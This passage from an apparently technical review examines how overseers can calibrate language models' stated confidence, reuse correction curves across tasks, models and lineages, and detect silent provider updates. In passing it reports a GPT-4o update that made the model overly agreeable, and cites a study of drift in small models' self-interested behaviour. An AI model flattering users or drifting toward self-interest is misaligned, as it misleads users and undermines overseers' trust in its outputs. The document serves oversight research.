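Yax and colleagues then asked what the trained prediction was tracking. One candidate was accuracy. The other was consistency, which measures how concentrated the model's probabilities are on a single option, right or wrong:

$$\text{consistency} = 1 - \frac{H(p)}{\log M}$$

H is the entropy of the model's distribution over M options. A model that puts 97% on one wrong option out of four and 1% on each of the others has a consistency of 0.88 and an accuracy of 0.01. On arithmetic questions close to the training data, Qwen3.5-9B's predictions correlated at 0.99 with accuracy and 0.84 with consistency. On medical topics outside the training data, they correlated at 0.81 with accuracy and 0.94 with consistency. Models trained on arithmetic also switched to tracking consistency when the questions came from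 medicine or general science.

A model trained for calibration can do well on questions like its developer's and still be badly overconfident about mistakes it makes consistently on an overseer's task. These were small models answering without written reasoning, and larger ones may generalize better. But an overseer who knows that a developer trained for calibration still needs to measure it.

### Do models inherit their parent's errors?

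Many models are trained from another model, so an overseer might hope to reuse what is known about the parent. Wang and colleagues provide the most direct evidence that models inherit how they misstate confidence. They found that the habit of stating a few high confidence numbers persisted after reinforcement learning that explicitly penalized it.

Zeng and colleagues' results include two models, each made by adding reinforcement learning to a fine-tuned parent. Across six sets of questions, the models' expected calibration error (ECE) differed from their parents' by 0.05 on average. The parents' ECE differed by 0.21 from that of Alibaba's chat models, which use the same Qwen base but were trained differently. In this rough comparison, the most recent parent was a much better guide to a model's ECE than the original base or the family name "Qwen". However, similar accuracy explains much of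 the resemblance between the models and their parents, and two pairs are too few for a general rule.

Fine-tuning that targets confidence can quickly remove an inherited error. The same Qwen3-8B that began 59 points overconfident on science questions was 12 points underconfident after one version of Zhang and colleagues' remedy. A correction based on the parent model would have made the new model even more underconfident.

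Students do not reliably take on a teacher's calibration either. On short factual questions, R1 had an ECE of 0.324, while the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on its reasoning had an ECE of 0.702. R1 was right 30% of the time, and its mean stated confidence was at most 62%. The student was right only 7% of the time, but its mean stated confidence was probably near 77%.

No study has yet settled this question. A good one would give the same parent model several kinds of further training, hold accuracy roughly equal, and compare the full relation between stated confidence and correctness before and after that training. It would also need to use large models, because most of the controlled experiments here used models with 14 billion parameters or fewer. Whether a correction curve fitted on a parent model works on its descendants is a separate question that also depends on the task.

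An overseer also needs to know a model's lineage to use it as evidence. Publishers of open models often name the parent model, and the chain can cross several organizations, as it does from Alibaba through DeepSeek to Skywork-OR1. Developers of closed models rarely describe the training stages in enough detail, and they can change a model without announcing it. Lee found that GPT-4o was 60 points overconfident on the matching task and GPT-5.6 Sol only 1 point, and suggests that OpenAI may have trained for calibration in between. But GPT-5.6 Sol was 16 points overconfident on Sánchez's documents. An overseer outside OpenAI can't tell whether the company did no such training or did it and improved calibration only on questions similar to those used in training, as Yax and colleagues would predict.

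## Does a correction fitted on one model or task work on another?

A correction fitted on another model or task often helps when a model's stated confidence is far too high, but it can make accurate confidence worse. An overseer has to mark some answers from the new task to find out which has happened. There is less evidence about reusing corrections across models than across tasks, and most of it also favours fitting each model separately. An overseer can still use a model's family and size to make a first guess, but a few dozen marked answers should outweigh it.

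### One temperature for many models

Shen directly compared three of the policies on 14 model-task pairs by fitting one temperature for all the pairs, one for each task, and one for each pair. The uncorrected figure below is the average of Shen's separate results for the same pairs.

| Correction | Mean ECE over 14 pairs |
|---|---|
| None | 0.224 |
| One temperature for all | 0.157 |
| One temperature per task | 0.155 |
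| One temperature per model-task pair | 0.072 |

A single temperature for all models and both tasks removed about 30% of the error, because most of the models were overconfident and lowering their stated confidence helped on average. Using a separate temperature for each task removed almost no further error, since different models needed very different corrections even on the same questions. For example, Gemma3-4B needed a temperature of 3.24 on ARC and 57.8 on TruthfulQA, while Qwen2.5-7B needed 0.97 and 8.94.

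Shen's conclusion that "knowing the model halves the error" goes slightly beyond the test, because the last row uses both the model and the task. Shen did not try one temperature per model across both tasks, or one per family or size class. The temperatures above suggest that a single value per model would also have done badly. The test also leaves out the eight pairs that no temperature could correct.

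Pooling can also hide the errors that a correction should remove. *Recalibrating a Typed-Decision Model in an Afternoon* (Khan and Misri, 2026) examines Laya, a model with 421 million parameters that reads a text and chooses among options supplied by the user. Laya computes a probability for each option rather than stating one in words, but pooling works the same way. On 1,065 synthetic items, mostly customer-support messages, its overall ECE was 0.073. When Khan and Misri grouped the questions by type and number of options, the average ECE of the groups was 0.143. Laya was overconfident on questions with twelve options, where its mean confidence was 95% and its accuracy was 72%, and underconfident on those with three to five, where its mean confidence was 63% and its accuracy was 69%. These errors partly cancelled in the overall figure.

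Using one temperature for all the groups raised the overall calibration error (ECE) to 0.173. The best single temperature was 2.43, but the best value was 4.20 for twelve-option questions and 0.75 for those with three to five options. With a separate temperature for each group, overall ECE fell to 0.039 and the average across groups fell to 0.073. Calibration also varied within groups. Among the questions with three to five options, Laya was 22 points underconfident on Japanese texts and 15 points overconfident on Arabic ones.

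### Moving a threshold to a new task

An overseer may be tempted to reuse an acceptance threshold as well as a correction. Shen chose thresholds on ARC that kept errors among accepted answers within 20%, then applied them to TruthfulQA:

| Model | Raw confidence: accepted | Wrong among accepted | Temperature fitted per task: accepted | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 99.8% | 30.8% | 100.0% | 30.8% |
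| Qwen2.5-14B | 99.8% | 21.3% | 100.0% | 21.5% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 95.9% | 49.6% | 97.9% | 49.9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 14.4% | 50.6% | 0.0% | – |
| Gemma3-12B | 99.4% | 32.6% | 34.8% | 20.9% |

With raw confidence, all five models exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Only the smallest excess could be due to chance. The two Qwen models and Gemma3-12B got almost 90% of the ARC questions right, so a threshold that accepted nearly every answer met the limit there. The same threshold also accepted nearly every answer on the harder questions.

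Fitting a separate temperature for each task worked only for Gemma3-12B. Llama3.1-8B's confidence barely separated right answers from wrong ones on TruthfulQA, so no correction curve could make its accepted answers much more accurate. For Gemma3-4B, the moved threshold accepted no answers, which is safe but leaves reviewers to check all of them.

### Moving a curve to a new task

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify*, ran the largest test of borrowed curves for stated confidence. Each of 13 models, acting as a judge, saw a question, a reference answer and a small model's reply, and stated a number from 0 to 1 for how correct the reply was. The test used 40 questions from each of eight kinds of task, including mathematics, summaries and code. Afrin and Shihab fitted curves on one task and tested them on another, making 1,176 transfers in all. They never moved a curve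 from one judge to another.

Their main results come from 448 of these transfers, using eight judges with 1.1 to 7 billion parameters. They fitted each borrowed curve on 24 answers from another task and each local curve on 16 answers from the new one. The judges' uncorrected confidence had a mean Brier score of 0.414.

| Method | Borrowed: Brier score | Borrowed: worse than raw | Local: Brier score | Local: worse than raw |
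|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature scaling | 0.267 | 13% | 0.243 | 9% |
| Platt scaling | 0.362 | 34% | 0.278 | 12% |

Afrin and Shihab's abstract contrasts 34% for borrowed Platt scaling with 9% for local temperature scaling, but these figures differ in both the method and the source of labels. For temperature scaling alone, the difference between 13% (borrowed) and 9% (local) is well within the study's margin of error. For Platt scaling, local labels clearly helped.

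The good result for borrowed temperatures is less impressive than it looks, because their average Brier score was slightly worse than the 0.25 that results from stating 50% for every answer. These judges were so badly calibrated that almost any move towards 50% helped, and a high temperature always moves numbers towards 50%.

Platt scaling can make stated confidences less accurate on a new task, because the shift it applies depends on how often answers were right on the old one. In about a fifth of the borrowed fits, the slope was almost zero, so the correction replaced every stated confidence with roughly the old task's accuracy. If 20% of answers were right on the old task and 80% are right on the new one, every corrected number will be about 60 points too low. Platt scaling is the safer default when an overseer has enough labels from the task itself, but an overseer who has to borrow a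 correction should use temperature scaling.

Borrowed Platt curves seemed to work worse for judges whose raw confidence was more accurate. For four judges of 7 to 9 billion parameters, whose raw Brier score was 0.299 (lower is better), borrowed curves did harm in 55% of transfers. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, which started at 0.232, borrowed curves raised the score by 0.052 on average, while curves fitted on 16 local answers lowered it by 0.052 and never did harm. Only one strong model was tested, on 24 answers per task, but the direction makes sense because a correction fitted elsewhere can do more damage to confidence that is already nearly right.

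### When two tasks are similar enough

Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata (2026), in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models*, tested when a curve can survive a move. They kept one model, Qwen3-8B, and moved histogram-binning corrections among four question sets. Their score was the model's token probability for "True" when asked whether its answer was correct, so the results may not carry over exactly to stated confidence. These are the Brier scores, with the model's accuracy on each set:

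| Fitted on | Tested on MMLU (83% right) | MMLU-Pro (75%) | TriviaQA (62%) | PopQA (21%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.233 | 0.359 | 0.294 | 0.382 |
| MMLU | 0.137 | 0.187 | 0.259 | 0.464 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.142 | 0.184 | 0.247 | 0.437 |
| TriviaQA | 0.195 | 0.255 | 0.209 | 0.242 |
| PopQA | 0.439 | 0.461 | 0.319 | 0.148 |

A correction fitted on either MMLU or MMLU-Pro, two multiple-choice tests on similar subjects, worked almost as well on the other. But in 5 of the 12 cases where a correction fitted on one test was used on another, the score was worse than with no correction. All five involved PopQA, where the model was right far less often. The correction fitted on TriviaQA still helped on PopQA, perhaps because both tests ask for short facts.

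Fedorova and colleagues made the correction transfer better by using information about how the model reasoned. A second model read the reasoning and answered ten yes-or-no questions about it, such as whether it expressed uncertainty or took two different answers seriously. The researchers then corrected the scores separately for groups of answers that shared these features. This worked better than the plain correction in all 12 transfers and better than leaving the scores uncorrected in 11. When they moved the correction from MMLU-Pro to PopQA, the Brier score was 0.203 instead of 0.437. Signs of doubt in the reasoning seem to have a more consistent meaning across tasks than a given score does. An overseer can use this method only if the provider shows the reasoning.

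### Why the new task has to supply labels

No method can guarantee calibration on a new task without labels from that task, unless the overseer assumes something about how the two tasks are related. Afrin and Shihab give a short proof. Suppose that all the answers on the new task look alike to the method and carry the same stated confidence. In one possible world, 25% of them are right, and in another, 75% are. The unlabelled data are identical in both worlds, so the method has to return the same corrected number q in both. Its worst error is then

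$$\max\left(\left|q-\tfrac{1}{4}\right|,\ \left|q-\tfrac{3}{4}\right|\right) \ge \tfrac{1}{4}$$

If a model's accuracy on the new task could be either 25% or 75%, a correction fitted on the old task can do no better than return 50%, which is wrong by 25 points in both cases. More labels from the old task don't help, because they are compatible with either accuracy.

An overseer can give more weight to old examples that resemble the new ones. In theory this recovers the new task's error exactly, provided that the same question and answer would have the same chance of being right on either task and that the old task includes every kind of question found in the new one. Afrin and Shihab showed that it works on artificial data built to meet these conditions. On their real tasks, a simple program could identify almost perfectly from the wording which task a question came from, so there were hardly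 any similar examples to favour. The weighted and unweighted Platt curves had the same mean Brier score, 0.362. A second method, which assumes that only the share of right answers changes between tasks, left the confidence numbers worse than the raw ones in 49% of transfers.

Comparing accuracy on the two tasks is not a reliable check either. Suppose a model states 25% confidence on half of its answers and 75% on the other half, and is right at those rates on the old task, so its accuracy is 50%. On a new task, it could be right on 75% of the answers it gives at 25% and on 25% of those it gives at 75%. Its accuracy would still be 50%, but every stated confidence would be off by 50 points. In the main experiment, the difference in accuracy between two tasks had a correlation of only 0.25 with the effect of a borrowed Platt curve, and the margin of error included zero. With replies from a different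 small model, the correlation was 0.09.

Measuring accuracy on the new task requires labels, which are more useful for fitting a curve to that task. Afrin and Shihab also built a formal test that rejects a borrowed curve when its error must exceed a set limit. In simulations with 1,024 labels from each task, the test rejected only 13% of the curves that exceeded the limit.

### Moving a correction to another model

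*From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* tested whether correction curves fitted on one model or question set worked on another, using mathematics questions and five open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters. Curves often transferred better in one direction than in the other, and success depended on the particular pair of models and question sets. These curves corrected token probabilities, and no comparable test exists for stated confidence.

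Kargi and Salinas (2026), in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings*, provide indirect evidence about families. They had eight open models score pairs of chatbot replies from 1 to 10 on six criteria. They then converted the average difference in score, s, into the probability that a person would prefer the first reply:

$$P(\text{first reply preferred}) = \sigma(\beta s)$$

Each judge has its own constant β, fitted to human votes. A low β means that the judge's score differences exaggerate how strongly people prefer one reply over another. The values ranged from 0.36 to 0.60. Gemma 4's two models had 0.38 and 0.54, GPT-OSS's two had 0.46 and 0.58, and Qwen's two had 0.50 and 0.60. Models from the same family differed by 0.13 on average, slightly more than the 0.11 between models from different families. Knowing a judge's family therefore didn't help predict its β here, though three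 pairs are too few to settle the question.

One result from the same judges hints that family can matter. For five judges outside the Qwen family, reusing the old constant on a French-language collection raised the average error in the resulting ratings only from 32.0 to 32.3 points. On that collection, both Qwen judges' score differences were only weakly related to human votes, and their refitted constants fell to 0.13 and 0.14, while the other judges' were between 0.30 and 0.37. The two Qwen judges may have failed for different reasons, since Qwen3-32B changed its choice in 47% of comparisons when the replies swapped places, while Qwen3.5-27B was more consistent.

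Closely related models can need different corrections. Khan and Misri retrained Laya models 30 times, varying the data and random starting points, and calculated the correction that each version's published probabilities needed. On twelve-option questions, the released English model needed a temperature of 4.20, but nearly all the retrained versions needed between 0.8 and 1.25, which is close to no correction. On questions with three to five options, the released model was underconfident and needed 0.75, while the retrained versions needed between 1.03 and 2.08. Copying the released model's corrections would have made most of the retrained versions underconfident on the twelve-option questions and even more overconfident on those with three to five options.

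The released model also stores a table of temperatures for different groups of questions. None of the 30 retrained versions had one, possibly because the software requires at least 2,000 items per group to fit it. These 30 versions are variations on one training recipe and are much smaller than a typical chatbot, so they count as one strong example rather than 30 independent ones.

### Family as a first guess

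The case for using family is strongest when an overseer has just adopted a model and has few marked answers from it. Even a weak clue is then better than none, provided that the overseer gives it limited weight. A standard way to do this is to treat the relatives' record as a fixed number of imaginary observations. If relatives are right at rate p₀ when they state a certain confidence, and the overseer counts this as m observations, then after k right answers out of n from the new model the estimate is

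$$\hat{p} = \frac{m\,p_0 + k}{m + n}$$

Suppose a model's relatives are right 75% of the time when their stated confidence is 90%, and the overseer counts this record as 20 observations, 15 right and 5 wrong. Of the new model's first 30 answers at that confidence, 16 are right. The overseer estimates the new model's accuracy at that confidence as (15 + 16) / (20 + 30), or 62%. After 300 such answers, 160 of them right, the estimate is 175 / 320, or 55%, close to the model's own rate of 53%. The relatives' record has 40% of the weight in the first estimate and about 6% in the second.

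The result depends on m. An overseer who counted the family record as 200 observations would still estimate 72% after the first 30 answers. The appropriate weight depends on how much relatives differ from one another. If their true rates have a standard deviation of s around p₀, then

$$m = \frac{p_0(1-p_0)}{s^2} - 1$$

A weight of 20 around a rate of 75% assumes that rates vary across the family with a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. Shen's results allow a rough check. The five Qwen2.5 models stated similar confidence on ARC, so we can use their accuracy as a rough measure of how often they are right at a typical stated confidence. Their accuracies have a standard deviation of 23 points, which gives the family record a weight of about 3. For the three largest models alone, the standard deviation is 9 points and the weight is about 16. Three models are far too few for a firm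 estimate, but the comparison suggests that a family's record is a much better guide when the models are also similar in size and the task is the same.

No published study appears to have tested a starting guess, based on a model's family, for how to correct its stated confidence. The closest support comes from *Thermometer* (2024), which describes a method for predicting a suitable temperature for each task. Temperatures predicted for the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2-Chat also improved the calibration of the 13-billion-parameter version, and those for Flan-T5-XL improved the calibration of the larger Flan-UL2. However, these are old models, and the method corrected token probabilities rather than stated confidence. The results were compared with uncorrected probabilities, which doesn't show whether temperatures from an unrelated model would have worked just as well.

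*Generalized Correctness Models* (2025) supports pooling data across model families. A Qwen3-8B model trained on records of which answers several models had got right predicted correctness better than versions trained on a single model's record. The paper also tests this predictor on two models left out of training, Phi-3-mini and Qwen3-32B. Unlike a correction curve, which takes only one number as input, the predictor is a language model and can learn which questions are hard for most models.

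A proper test would leave out one model at a time and estimate its calibration curve from 10, 30 and 100 graded answers, using a starting guess based on either its family or all other models. Family would be useful only if the family-based guess led to more accurate estimates.

### The cost of separate curves

One objection to separate curves is the number of labels they need, which came to 40,000 marked answers in the earlier example of ten models on twenty tasks. But where a program can compare answers with a key, the overseer needs only 200 questions per task, or 4,000 in all, and can give the same questions to every model. People have to mark all 40,000 answers only if a program can't check them, as with summaries or advice.

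Separate curves can also do well with fewer than 200 labels. In Khan and Misri's tests on Laya, temperature scaling needed 10 labelled items per group to bring the groups' average ECE below 65% of its original value. Platt scaling needed 20, histogram binning 40 and isotonic regression 80. Platt scaling overtook temperature scaling at 40 items per group, and with up to 320 it reached an average ECE of 0.046, against 0.078 for temperature scaling. Laya's temperatures can bring the top option's probability below 50% because they act on the probabilities of all the options. A temperature applied to a single stated number can't move it from above 50% to below, so an overseer who relies on stated confidence needs Platt scaling if the model is usually wrong, even with few labels.

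The other objection is that a curve fitted on few answers will fit the noise in them, which is a real risk with flexible methods. Isotonic regression brought the average ECE of Laya's groups to zero on the items used for fitting, but the average was 0.108 on held-out items. In a group of only 25 items, every corrected confidence was exactly 0 or 1. With temperature scaling, the average ECE barely differed between the fitting items (0.074) and the held-out items (0.073).

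Borrowing avoids this random error but adds a systematic one, and the two can be compared. Suppose a borrowed correction is wrong by d on average, and the overseer could instead estimate the model's true rate p from n marked answers. The squared error of that estimate is p(1 − p)/n on average, so the local estimate is better when

$$n > \frac{p(1-p)}{d^2}$$

If the true rate is 75%, an overseer needs about 19 marked answers from the new model or task to beat a borrowed correction that is 10 points off, 75 if it is 5 points off and about 470 if it is 2 points off. Qwen2.5-7B's correction was about 19 points off when moved from ARC to TruthfulQA, so six marked answers from TruthfulQA would have done better on average. These counts are for estimating a single average rate, and a full curve needs more. Two tasks as alike as MMLU and MMLU-Pro can reasonably share one curve once a small marked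 sample from each has confirmed that they agree.

Random splits of the data can make a local curve look better than it is. Separate temperatures improved 31 of 33 versions of Laya when Khan and Misri split their items at random, but only 21 when they held back one whole set of items at a time. Holding back whole sets also raised the released model's average ECE across groups from 0.073 to 0.099. An overseer should therefore test a curve on a later batch of work or a different source of questions, as well as on a random share of the answers used to build it.

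The number of errors in the sample also matters. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* found that isotonic regression often worked with as few as 50 labelled answers, though the number needed depended on how hard the questions were. A model that is right 96% of the time makes about two mistakes in 50 answers, too few to show whether its mistakes come at 80% or 99% confidence. On such a task, the overseer can estimate the overall error rate from a small sample, but has to mark several hundred answers to learn how the error rate varies with confidence.

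## What happens to a correction when the model is updated?

A correction holds only for the model the overseer measured. When the provider changes that model, the correction can become wrong at once, even if the model's name stays the same. An overseer can detect a change in stated confidence without marking any answers, but detecting a change in accuracy takes newly marked answers, often a hundred or more at each confidence level that matters.

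### How a correct curve becomes wrong

Suppose a model states 90% confidence on every answer to one kind of question and is right 85% of the time. The overseer fits a Platt curve that turns 90% into 85% and skips review for any answer whose corrected confidence is above 80%. Of every 1,000 answers, 150 are wrong and go unreviewed, which the overseer has decided to accept.

After the provider updates the model, the model still states 90% confidence but is right only 75% of the time. The correction curve's only input is the stated confidence, so it still returns 85%. All 1,000 answers still skip review, and 250 of them are now wrong. No program reports an error, because every reply has the expected format and every number is in its usual range.

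Other updates have different effects. The table assumes that the overseer's curve has a slope of 1 and a shift of −0.46.

| After the update | Stated | Right | Old curve gives | Visible without labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 90% | 85% | 85% | – |
| Accuracy falls | 90% | 75% | 85% | No |
| Stated confidence rises | 95% | 85% | 92% | Yes |
| Both fall | 85% | 75% | 78% | Yes |

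The overseer can't see the most harmful change in this table. The change in the last row is easy to see, but the old curve is only three points off there.

### What can change behind a fixed name

A model snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-08-06, is a dated version meant to stay fixed. An alias, such as gpt-4o, is a name that the provider can point to a newer version. Google says that its cloud service's auto-updated Gemini aliases always point to the latest stable model, according to *Silent Updates* (2026). An overseer who uses an alias therefore accepts in advance that the model may change at unknown times.

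A provider can also change the weights without announcing a new version. In April 2025, users noticed that GPT-4o had become unusually agreeable. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (Ristea and Mavroudis, 2026) recounts that OpenAI traced this to a training update that gave too much weight to users' short-term approval, and reversed the update within four days. The model was called GPT-4o throughout. A quarterly check would probably have missed the episode, and a curve fitted during those four days would have been out of date once the update was reversed.

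A provider can change the system prompt, its standing instructions to the model, without changing the weights. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) counts three incidents in 2025 in which a modified system prompt reached users of xAI's Grok on X. xAI blamed two on rogue employees and one on a bad update. *API-TAIL* (2026) notes that honest providers also change default system prompts and sampling settings without documenting the changes.

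Reasoning settings matter too, since reasoning before answering can greatly change both accuracy and stated confidence. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) recorded that a Claude model's behaviour changed while its identifier stayed fixed, with its use of reasoning rising from 59% to 100%. Huang's explanation is that the vendor promises to keep the weights fixed, but not the software that serves them.

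Zhu, Ye and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* that some providers may quietly serve quantized or fine-tuned variants to save money. *Silent Updates* found that only one of seven hosting companies disclosed the numerical precision of the models it served. Quantization alone may not harm a correction much, since it made little difference in Tao and colleagues' tests.

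The serving software affects a model's output even when the weights are identical. *Behavioral Consistency in Machine Learning* (2026) ran Qwen2.5-7B in nine configurations and found that changing only the batch size, the number of requests processed together, changed the model's top choice of token on 1.0% of prompts. On most of these prompts, two tokens were almost equally likely. A change this small would rarely invalidate a correction, but a serving fault, such as cutting replies short or dropping part of the prompt, could.

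### How often it happens

Chauvin and colleagues monitored 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve particular models, for up to six months in 2025. Every hour, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities for the first token of the reply. They flagged only large, sudden shifts, and found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. Of these, 34 affected open-weight models, which users might expect to be the most stable. The researchers asked some of the providers about the changes. Two did not reply and two declined to give details, though one of the latter, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly.

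OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes over a combined 6.9 years of monitoring. This is reassuring, but it is compatible with a true rate of up to about 0.4 changes per endpoint per year. It is also weak evidence about other hosts of the same models. Microsoft's Azure service had two suspected changes on four endpoints, including one on GPT-4o.

Ristea and Mavroudis studied a different signal, the "system fingerprint" that OpenAI returned with each reply to identify the configuration that produced it. Between March and May 2026, they sent the same prompt 11,600 times to each of six OpenAI model names. The snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06 returned 129 different fingerprints, and even the most stable snapshot returned 37. OpenAI does not document exactly what the fingerprint covers, and a new one doesn't necessarily mean that the model behaves differently. The two studies are compatible if OpenAI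 often changes how it serves a snapshot but seldom changes the snapshot's output. The fingerprint is therefore of little use for detecting changes in behavior, and OpenAI's newer programming interface no longer returns it.

### What studies of updates have measured

No published study appears to have measured stated confidence across successive snapshots released under the same model name. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) warns that provider updates may alter calibration and limits its conclusions to the snapshots and dates it recorded, but it does not test an update. The available evidence on updates concerns other outputs, mostly scores and labels.

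*Same Papers, Different Verdicts* (Guo, 2026) reports the largest shifts. Twenty models reviewed submissions to a machine-learning conference on a scale from 1 to 4, where 3 or 4 means accept. On 183 randomly drawn papers, the share accepted was 52 percentage points lower with Claude Opus 5.5 than with Opus 4.6. On 60 papers, it was 53 points lower with Gemini 4 Hydrogen than with Gemini 3.8 Flash. These versions were announced, so users would have known that the model had changed, but anyone who kept the old acceptance threshold would have got very different decisions.

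The choice of threshold makes the shift look larger than it is. The models gave a 2 or a 3 in 473 of 475 reviews, so a drop of one point usually moved a paper from accept to reject. Overseers face the same problem with stated confidence. Models repeat a few round numbers, so a small shift can move most answers across a threshold at once. Not every update had this effect, since five of the eleven comparisons between consecutive generations stayed within 12 points.

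Guo also told the models that about 30% of submissions are accepted. Opus 4.6 then accepted 92% of the papers and Opus 5.5 accepted 12%, so each version still had to be measured even when the prompt stated the target rate. The two versions ranked papers fairly similarly, with a correlation of 0.73 on another 57 papers. Two runs of the same version correlated at 0.87 or 0.94, which suggests that the update changed how the model ranked papers as well as how many it accepted.

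Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, separate three effects of an update, using models that score research proposals. The scores can all move up or down together, which a new correction curve can fix. The order of the proposals can change, which no curve can fix. Or the scores can lose their resolution, so that most proposals get the same score, and then they are useless for choosing between proposals. Each effect showed up in at least one of the three pairs of open models:

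| Update | Main effect |
|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 (27 billion parameters) | Scores became more lenient by a third of a standard deviation |
| Gemma 3 to 4 (27 and 31 billion) | Weak proposals scored lower and strong ones higher |
| Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2 (24 billion) | 93% of proposals got the same score |

The new Mistral model still wrote a specific assessment of each proposal, so someone reading a sample of its replies could easily have missed the problem. On code reviews, the model could still tell good work from bad as well as it could before the update. An overseer therefore has to check an update separately on each kind of task.

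The oldest of these studies, *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2024), also comes closest to testing confidence. It compared five OpenAI models from 2022 and 2023 at spotting toxic comments. Across all possible updates between these models, accuracy fell in 58.8% of the combinations of prompt and update. One of these updates silently changed the model behind the alias gpt-3.5-turbo. On one data set, it cut accuracy from 76.7% to 67.1% with the simplest prompt but raised it by about four points with a prompt that included two worked examples. The newer snapshot's replies to the same prompt also agreed with one another less often. This agreement is a signal of confidence, though not stated confidence, and it changed while the model's alias stayed the same.

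Even answers with high agreement across repeated replies could become wrong after an update. Of the answers that went from right to wrong, 63.8% had the same label in all 20 replies. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for better predictors in newer open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The new model's token probability was the best predictor on multiple-choice questions and simple mathematics. On harder mathematics and code, it usually helped to add a measure of how differently the two versions rated the same text. No signal was best for every update, and combining several rarely helped. Most of these signals can be computed only for open models.

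### Did a dated GPT-4o snapshot change?

Liu (2026), in *A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics*, reports what looks like a large change in the model snapshot gpt-4o-2024-08-06. In the experiment, a program learns which of eleven answering strategies a judge model prefers on two kinds of task, and Liu measures how much learning on one kind alters the result on the other. With this snapshot as the judge, the effect averaged 1.18 in May 2026 (anything above about 0.5 counts as substantial) but was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that a silent update is "the only plausible explanation".

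Other explanations are at least as plausible. Liu accessed the model through a reseller, which could have served a different model or returned faulty replies. A judge whose preferences had changed should still produce somewhat noisy results, so eight exact zeros look more like a program that had stopped learning from the judge's replies. Exact zeros were also common elsewhere in the study, including in 97% of runs where a DeepSeek model judged its own answers. Liu excluded another GPT-4o result, which had zeros for both preference and accuracy, as a data artifact.

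On 27 June, Liu repeated the test on the same snapshot through another service, and the strong effect returned. The paper calls this repeat an official replication in one place but says elsewhere that nobody attempted one. If OpenAI had updated the snapshot, it would have had to undo the update within weeks, so a reseller or software fault is the likelier cause, although Liu's data can't rule out an update. The case still matters to overseers because the judge's output had become useless while the model's name stayed the same. An overseer should run checks through the same route as the real work and keep the raw replies, to help tell a changed model from a broken connection.

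### What an overseer can detect without labels

A shift in stated confidence is quick to detect because every reply contains the number. Suppose a model states 95% confidence on 42% of its answers before an update and on 52% afterward. About 390 replies from each version are enough to detect that change four times out of five, and a busy service collects that many in hours. A change in the mix of incoming questions can also shift stated confidence, so the overseer should confirm the result by sending both versions the same questions or by comparing new replies with stored ones.

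Other methods look for any change in the model. Chauvin and colleagues' method could detect a single step of fine-tuning on small open models. Hourly checks with it would cost about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1 prices, while asking 100 algebra questions every hour would cost $332 and detect less. But only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers, returned the token probabilities the method needs.

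*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) gets around this by searching for prompts on which a model is almost undecided between two tokens, so that even a small change in the model visibly alters how often it writes each one. The method needs only the model's text output and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next cheapest text-only method. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead uses one fixed set of ordinary prompts for every model, which avoids a new search after each change.

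An alarm from any of these methods shows only that the output has changed. Harmless changes in serving software affect the undecided prompts most, so some alarms will have no practical importance. In the example at the start of this section, an alarm would not show that accuracy had fallen from 85% to 75%. These methods are most useful for deciding when to pay for labels.

### How many labelled answers it takes

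The number of labels depends mainly on how small a fall the overseer wants to catch. Suppose the overseer knows that answers with 90% stated confidence used to be right at a rate of p₀, and wants to detect a fall to p₁. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of catching the fall, the usual approximation is

$$n = \left(\frac{1.96\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.84\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_0 - p_1}\right)^2$$

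The 1.96 comes from the false-alarm rate and the 0.84 from the chance of catching the fall. For a fall from 85% to 75%, the numerator is 1.96 × 0.357 + 0.84 × 0.433 = 1.064. Dividing by 0.10 and squaring gives 113 answers.

Few overseers know the old rate that well, since a curve fitted on 200 answers leaves it uncertain by several points. If the overseer has to estimate the old rate too, each version needs its own sample:

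| Fall in the share of right answers | Old rate known | Old rate also estimated |
|---|---|---|
| 85% to 75% | 113 | 250 from each version |
| 85% to 80% | 430 | 905 from each version |

These counts cover only answers at one level of stated confidence. GPT-5.2 stated exactly 95 on 42% of the questions in Dai and Wang's tests, so an overseer would need about 270 questions to collect 113 answers at that level. Levels the model uses less often would require many more questions.

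Asking both versions the same questions can greatly reduce the number needed, because only questions that one version gets right and the other gets wrong show a difference. Suppose the update turns 12% of answers from right to wrong and 2% from wrong to right, a net fall of 10 points. About 108 shared questions are then enough, compared with 250 for each version if the two are asked different questions. If the update turns 15% one way and 5% the other, about 155 are needed. The saving applies to questions on which both versions state about the same confidence. If the overseer has kept the old version's marked replies, only the new replies need marking.

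*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) adds a useful check to this design, which is to first compare two runs of the same version to see how large a difference chance alone produces. Kaplan studied harmful and self-interested behaviour in two small models, not confidence, but the method carries over. It also treats several paraphrases of one question as a single item, because a model tends to get them all right or all wrong. An overseer who counted 20 questions in six wordings each as 120 independent answers would be far too sure of the result.

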